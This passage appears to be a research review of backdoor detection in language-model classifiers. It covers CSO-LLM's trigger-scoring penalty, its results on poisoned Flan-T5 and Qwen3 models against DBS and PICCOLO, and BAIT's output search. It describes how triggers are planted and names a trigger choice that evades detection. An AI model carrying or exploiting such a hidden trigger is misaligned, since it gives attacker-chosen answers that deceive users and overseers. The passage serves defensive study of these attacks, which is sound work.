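Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured this in Flan-T5-small, a small language model that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned one copy so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" would make negative reviews come out as positive, which it did every time. They scored each candidate phrase z for a class t by

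M(z) = average of [ p(true class) − p(t) ] over texts from other classes, with z added

A score near 1 means the phrase has no effect, and −1 means the model confidently gives every text the label t. The best three-token phrase for "positive" scored −0.999 in the poisoned model and −0.997 in a clean one. The real trigger ranked only 1,892nd. The backdoor had added a short phrase that makes the model answer "positive", but equally short phrases could already do this, so the target class was no closer than before.

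A related difficulty arose in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on language models, where many strings that the organisers had not planted also produced the attacker's output.

### Searching for words that do not belong to the class

To look past such phrases, Li and colleagues adapted the orthogonalization penalty that Yang and colleagues developed for images. They minimise

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

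where C(z) compares two shifts in the network's internal features. One is the shift that the phrase causes, and the other is the shift from a text of another class to an ordinary text of class t. C is their average cosine similarity, so a word such as "effective" gets a high penalty for the class "positive". In the poisoned film-review model, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by M alone and second with the penalty. The full trigger tended to shift the features slightly away from those of ordinary positive reviews, which is good evidence that it reached the label by a different route.

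One version of the detector searches over real tokens. It keeps the 20 best candidates, adds a token to each and repeats until the score stops improving much. The other version adds freely adjustable vectors instead of tokens, which is faster but cannot identify the trigger.

The table shows how many of ten backdoors were found, with the correct target class, for the trigger "Tell me seriously" and the one-token trigger "mb". The ranges cover different ways of poisoning the data. Qwen3-4B sorted questions into seven topics, and Flan-T5-small sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative.

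| Method | Qwen3, three tokens | Qwen3, one token | Clean Qwen3 flagged | Flan-T5, three tokens | Flan-T5, one token | Clean Flan-T5 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 9–10 | 9–10 | 1 | 9–10 | 9–10 | 0 |
| CSO-LLM, free vectors | 8 | 9–10 | 2 | 8–10 | 7–10 | 1 |
| Real tokens, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DBS | 2–5 | 3–5 | 9 | 2–4 | 1–5 | 7 |
| PICCOLO | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 4–8 | 6–9 | 0 |

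Trigger length made little difference to detection by CSO-LLM but mattered more for recovering the trigger. In Qwen3-4B, the search with real tokens recovered "mb" from all 20 models that contained it. It recovered all 30 tokens of the longer trigger when the poisoned texts had wrong labels. When the attacker had added the trigger only to texts that already belonged to the target class, the search recovered 25 of the 30 tokens, so between five and eight of the ten triggers were recovered in full.

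The search without the penalty also recovered "mb" from all 20 models but detected none of their backdoors. The trigger was evidently among the most effective single tokens for its class, but ordinary words were probably just as effective for another class. For the three-token trigger, the same search recovered only 13 of 60 tokens, because many combinations of ordinary words worked about as well as the real one.

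These results are strong, but they come from a narrow test. The main comparisons use two triggers, and Li and colleagues tuned their settings on practice backdoors with the trigger "nb cf", a rare string like "mb". They also limited the Qwen3 search to about 58,000 English tokens. Even with this limit, the version with real tokens took about 23 hours on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the version with free vectors.

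An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. Both versions still found most backdoors with the trigger "magnificent", but neither found any with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues also tried 20 other words of praise on the "fabulous magnificent" models. The median word turned 42% of negative texts positive, compared with 13% in models trained on "Tell me seriously". Training on one phrase had apparently made the target class easier to reach with many related words that the attacker never planted. Testing the same words on a clean model would give a firmer baseline.

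All these tests use a language model as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers. When a backdoor can produce any text, there is no list of classes whose distances a defender could compare. BAIT, which the Purdue team used to win TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, so it doesn't need to measure how small a change would activate the backdoor. Backdoor training links the words of that output so strongly that the model tends to complete it from the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token as a starting point and flags the model if a continuation has unusually high probability. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an output together.
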